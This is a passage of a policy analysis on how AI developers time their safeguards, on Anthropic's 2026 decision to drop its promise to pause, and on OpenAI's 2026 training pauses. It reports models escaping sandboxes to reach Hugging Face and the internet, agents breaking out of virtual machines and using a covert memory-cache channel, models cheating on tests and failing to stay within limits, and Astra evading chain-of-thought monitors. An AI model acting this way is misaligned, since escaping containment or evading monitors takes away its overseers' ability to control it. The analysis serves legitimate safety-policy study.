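By the same formula, a developer would need a margin as long as the lead time itself, nine months in this case, to absorb a twofold speed-up. This is a strong argument for the earlier thresholds that Anthropic has considered. A threshold of 2 times would be reached after the margin had run out, but one of 1.2 or 1.3 times would leave the developer time to add staff or slow the next training run.

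The alarm should also respond to acceleration from any cause. Anthropic's threshold counts only acceleration that automation plausibly explains, so a developer couldn't reuse it unchanged.

Forecasts would need regular updates. OpenAI's old monthly reports would have been frequent enough for most safeguards, but Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months. If the pace of progress doubled just after one report and the next came six months later, models would by then have improved as much as they previously would have in a year. A developer could avoid relying on an outdated forecast by updating it whenever a new model did much better than expected.

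Safeguards that take several years, such as SL5, are an exception. Their slow parts need a fixed start date, and forecasts can help time only the final steps.

If a rule only requires a developer to start safeguard work, the developer could comply with a token effort, such as assigning one engineer. So the rule should specify a minimum, perhaps a named leader, a budget and a date for the first working prototype. The minimum should exceed what the developer is already doing, or it won't prompt any new work. In 2024, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees, but *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that about 8 percent were already working in areas related to security that May.

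Someone independent of the developer would also need to check the forecasts and lead times, since a developer could avoid an early start by assuming that AI progress will be slow or that safeguard work will be quick. Anthropic has committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, with more access than outside testers usually get. These evaluators could compare each forecast with what happened and check whether a team had started when the rule required it. That would be easier than judging whether a finished safeguard is good enough, because they would mostly check dates, staff and budgets.

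## What happens when a model reaches a new level before its safeguards are ready?

A developer that starts safeguard work too late needs a fallback rule. Until February 2026, Anthropic's rule was to find a stopgap as good as the missing safeguard, or stop. It has since given up most of that rule. OpenAI faced the problem in the summer of 2026, when it halted some of its most important training for two weeks. It stopped again for 11 days in September.

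### Stopgaps and halts

Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, covered models that needed ASL-3 safeguards before those safeguards were ready. Anthropic could use interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance. For example, it might limit misuse by blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, and protect the weights by moving them to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

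A stopgap can be ready sooner because it can be cruder. Much of the work on a misuse filter goes into blocking requests for help with a weapon without also blocking a biology student's homework. A developer willing to block both can finish much faster, though its customers get a worse product. Crude measures work less well for protecting model weights from theft, because restricting network access enough to stop thieves also shuts out most of the people and systems that use the model.

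METR listed promises to halt development when protections aren't ready among the shared elements of AI developers' policies. But Anthropic's promise had an exception for competition. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the AI policy research group GovAI, describe how the exception grew. The first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if even one rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

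### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, explains that the company had expected capability thresholds to build agreement about risk. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

The evidence on biological risk turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Its results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, as it did with ASL-3, but it couldn't expect a rival to stop work because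 of such evidence.

Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected to need some protections at higher levels that no single company could provide alone, and it gave SL5 security as an example. It could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic faced a *collective action problem*, in which each company would be safer if everyone slowed down but would lose out if it slowed down alone. Anthropic argues that if it paused and its rivals didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

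Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses Anthropic's starting position. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company with a clear lead has time to wait, so having one is the main case where Anthropic might still slow down alone to protect a future model.

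Some of Anthropic's commitments apply regardless of what its rivals do. It will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. For models capable of serious sabotage, it will publish details of their capabilities and how it monitors them. When it reaches the threshold for automated research, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. So when Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, its policy required it to keep working on those goals but did not require it to stop development.

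Anthropic also has to explain in its Risk Reports why it is going ahead. If part of the reason is that its model adds little to the danger already posed by others, the report must be approved by its board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. The company could therefore publish a finding that the risk was unacceptably high and still go ahead.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise in place that it won't fulfil, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They like the Risk Reports for covering some models that only employees use. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic will largely judge its own work.

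The collective action argument is convincing for safeguards that take years. If a developer were six months from a threshold that required SL5 and still had 42 months of work to do, it would have to pause for three years. No company is likely to do that while its rivals continue. The argument is much weaker for a safeguard that is a few weeks late, and Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for up to, say, two months. Williams and Freund suggest other fairly undemanding commitments it could have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level.

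### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's experience provides the best evidence of what a company does when its safeguards aren't ready. The table gives the main events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Models under test at OpenAI break out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
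| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Release of GPT-6 Astra, with limits on advanced cyber use |
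| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI begins an 11-day stop |
| 1 October | Frontier training restarts without live internet access |
| 17 November | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, after OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes an account of its new safety practices |

The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In the first stop, straight after the break-in, OpenAI kept its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

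Astra was not involved in the break-in, but it soon gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before, after several days of tests. It paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new controls and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model.

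Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required this slowdown. The framework has a strict rule for a model that has reached Critical, but OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, it declared Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. So OpenAI never publicly had a Critical model with inadequate safeguards.

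That timing is not strong evidence that OpenAI delayed the declaration, though it looks convenient. The company had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days, and this precaution did more for safety than an earlier label would have. The problem is that OpenAI itself determined when the model had reached the level, which safeguards it needed and when they were ready. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved the central team that assesses such risks. OpenAI denied this and said it has research leaders for each type of danger who report to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

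OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls, partly to gather evidence about how its models behaved. It paused work that fell short of the new rules and set no restart date. The pause would last "as long as it takes to get there," said Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is better than a fixed-length pause because work restarts when the safeguard is ready. In September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

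Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. OpenAI planned to extend them later to more people working on cyber defence. Limiting access this way is a stopgap of the kind Anthropic's old policy described, because a developer that has checked who its users are can rely less on filters.

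### The September stop and the model OpenAI held back

On 20 September, less than three weeks after the release, another model got past the new defences. The model, an AI agent in training, found a gap in OpenAI's network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Its questions included "What is the capital of France", according to The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026). The incident appears to have done little harm, but it showed that OpenAI's isolation was still incomplete.

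OpenAI's monitoring worked better than its response. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and nobody stopped it by hand for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. It added two independent layers of barriers and decided not to resume training the model involved.

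OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works from the computers that run the model, so researchers don't have to write a stop function into each experiment. This removes one cause of delay, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before the instruction is given, which made up most of the delay in September. OpenAI's other change, an automatic stop when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, is therefore at least as important.

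Training restarted without live internet access. Models that need to practise browsing use a stored copy of web material, which OpenAI calls an "offline world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI also set its own agents to attack the new defences. The agents escaped from some of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and found a hidden way to communicate through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks for models trying to collaborate. OpenAI's own tests found these flaws first, which is reassuring, but nobody knows how many remain.

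OpenAI also held back a finished model. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. A developer loses less by holding back a model when the next one is nearly ready, which may make such decisions easier while progress is fast.

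### Which safeguards were ready?

OpenAI had prepared much better for misuse by customers than for misbehaviour by models inside the company.

| Safeguard | In place before July | Added by the release on 3 September | Weakness found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse | Refusal training, classifiers, investigation of suspicious users | Stronger refusals, stricter limits for high-risk accounts | None described here |
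| Monitoring inside OpenAI | Coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning, but not all work with tools | All Astra work with tools, and all training and tests with tools for models at Sol's level or above | No automatic stop on 20 September |
| Isolation of research systems | Sandboxes, which models escaped in July | Stronger sandboxes, separate networks, fewer shared services | Network gap on 20 September, virtual machine flaws |
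| Alignment | Several long-running research projects | Stricter requirements, including tests a model must pass before internal use | GPT-6.1 did not reliably stay within its limits |

OpenAI introduced the misuse protections in February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, and improved them with each launch. GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra, already had classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's internal activity. For Astra, OpenAI mainly improved the model's own refusals. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. A determined attacker can try more than once, though, so OpenAI still needs its other protections.

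The research environment was less prepared. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, OpenAI already had the safeguards but had not applied them to the model that needed them. It had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest.

Pauses of a few weeks were long enough to be useful partly because OpenAI was mostly extending existing monitors to more models, moving work to better-isolated machines and removing weak points. A company can do that in weeks if it stops other work, but it can't build a shielded data centre or a new kind of chip in that time. The 27 days between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the model's release are therefore a poor guide to the lead time of a new safeguard, and much of the work for that release had begun in February or earlier.

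Astra's alignment also seems to have improved, mostly through projects that began before the pauses. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test after the break-in, and a model that avoids one known kind of cheating may still cheat in another way.

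OpenAI's monitoring became less effective as its models became more capable. The monitors rely partly on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a developer can finish a monitoring system on time and find that it works less well on the next model.

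### What the pauses cost

With OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20 percent, a company with a fixed number of chips can run only 83 percent (1 ÷ 1.2) as much activity as it could without monitoring. The effect on a whole training run is smaller because some of the computing goes into updating the model rather than running it. If running the model takes 60 percent of the computing, monitoring adds 12 percent to the total. OpenAI says the actual overhead varies a great deal between types of work.

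OpenAI has not published how much money or researcher time the stops took, but the two with known dates allow a rough estimate of how much progress it could have lost. The two-week pause and the 11-day stop lasted 25 days in total. The best models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch index, or about one point in 25 days. These two stops probably set OpenAI back by less than that because other work continued, though the partial restrictions in August and September added to the total.

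Pauses can also delay safety work. Alignment researchers need to run the same dangerous models, so they lost access to some of their experiments. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. In August, many other projects were still waiting to move, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

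When a developer has to strengthen safeguards in a hurry, they usually disrupt customers' legitimate work too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes do this, including during long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user can review the action and continue, but for companies that connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI expects to reduce the interruptions as it adjusts the safeguards.

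### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). A month before that report, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

Both companies stopped work after real incidents. Only OpenAI also cited a danger level, and it first stopped before it had any reason to think Astra was Critical. An incident is a poor signal to start preparing safeguards because the harm has already happened, but companies do seem willing to accept delays after one. By contrast, Anthropic had begun building its ASL-3 safeguards at least seven months before it needed them, and there was no comparable pause before it activated them.

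Anthropic's pauses also show that it still stops some work without a general promise to do so, which supports Williams and Freund's view that the old promise mattered less than it seemed. But losing some training environments for several weeks is a modest sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a six-month delay.

### Does slowing down restore the window?

When a developer pauses, each month without progress towards the threshold adds a month to its own preparation window. The hypothetical developer whose filter takes nine months to build was 5.1 months short when effective compute grew 81x a year. If it stopped all progress towards the threshold for 5.1 months and kept building the filter, it would eliminate the shortfall. A 25-day pause would eliminate about a sixth of it.

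A partial pause helps less:

time gained = length of pause × share of progress that stops

If a company pauses reinforcement learning for two months but still makes 60 percent of its usual progress through pretraining and better algorithms, it gains 0.8 months (2 × 0.4) for safeguard work. It may lose some of that gain later, because researchers can use the pause to improve methods that they apply as soon as training resumes. If the pause also stops the experiments the safeguard team needs, it delays the safeguards as much as the model's capabilities, and the shortfall stays the same.

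Slowing down can be as effective as pausing. If a threshold is four months away and the safeguard needs seven, the developer can either pause for three months or continue at four-sevenths of its normal pace. The slower pace may be better for safety research, since the team can test its work on models that gradually get closer to the threshold. But it is harder for outsiders to verify, because they can more easily tell whether a training run has stopped than how much it has slowed.

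None of this slows a rival. Suppose developer A reaches a danger level now, its rival B will reach it in three months, and each needs five months after reaching it to finish its safeguards.

| What happens | A lacks safeguards | B lacks safeguards | Total time with at least one unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | Months 0 to 5 | Months 3 to 8 | 8 months |
| Only A pauses, just short of the level | Never | Months 3 to 8 | 5 months |
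| Only A pauses, and B can adopt A's safeguards at once | Never | Months 3 to 5 | 2 months |
| Both pause until ready | Never | Never | None |

So a pause by one company can still reduce the danger, especially if the company shares what it builds. But A loses its three-month lead and ends up two months behind. If B is less careful than A, the less careful company will then reach the next danger level first. Anthropic's argument depends on this adding more danger than the pause removes, which is plausible for a long pause but much less so for one shorter than the company's lead.

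OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading company can pause for a few weeks without falling behind. After all its pauses, its GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch's index as Anthropic's best model. But Anthropic had paused some work too, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when only one company stops. Pachocki told reporters in August that it was very urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI, according to Business Today. Altman said the whole industry needed shared safety standards, though OpenAI was acting on its own for the time being.

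### Proposals to slow everyone down

On 12 September, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and gave the Hugging Face break-in as one of his reasons. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call to slow down.

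The steps depend on each other. In the example above, A would agree to pause for longer if it could be sure B had stopped too, and evaluators inside both companies could check this. A deal between American companies still wouldn't cover developers in other countries, which is why Amodei's plan also needs governments. The open letter that Jack Clark reproduced on his website describes this difficulty for both companies and countries.

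OpenAI has since said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. It also wants international agreement on how to decide when development should slow or stop. This comes closer to a common fallback rule than either company's framework does, but so far it is only a plan to seek agreement.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Like OpenAI's pauses, his example supports the view that companies can handle short delays by themselves. But this approach requires every company to be willing to delay, and a later launch doesn't protect anyone from a model the company already uses internally.

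The US government's opposition is a bigger obstacle. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). If the worry is that American companies would fall behind foreign ones, this is the same collective action problem, but between countries. A government with this worry has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals, because it could be willing to slow down if they did too.

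Governments and companies have taken some steps in that direction. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Auditors and an incident channel would help companies and countries check on each other, which any joint slowdown would require. But neither arrangement obliges a developer to wait until its safeguards are ready.

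In March, Williams and Freund argued that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has since answered much of that criticism with Amodei's essays and a draft bill. But it gave up its own promise in February, and by December no law or agreement had replaced that promise.
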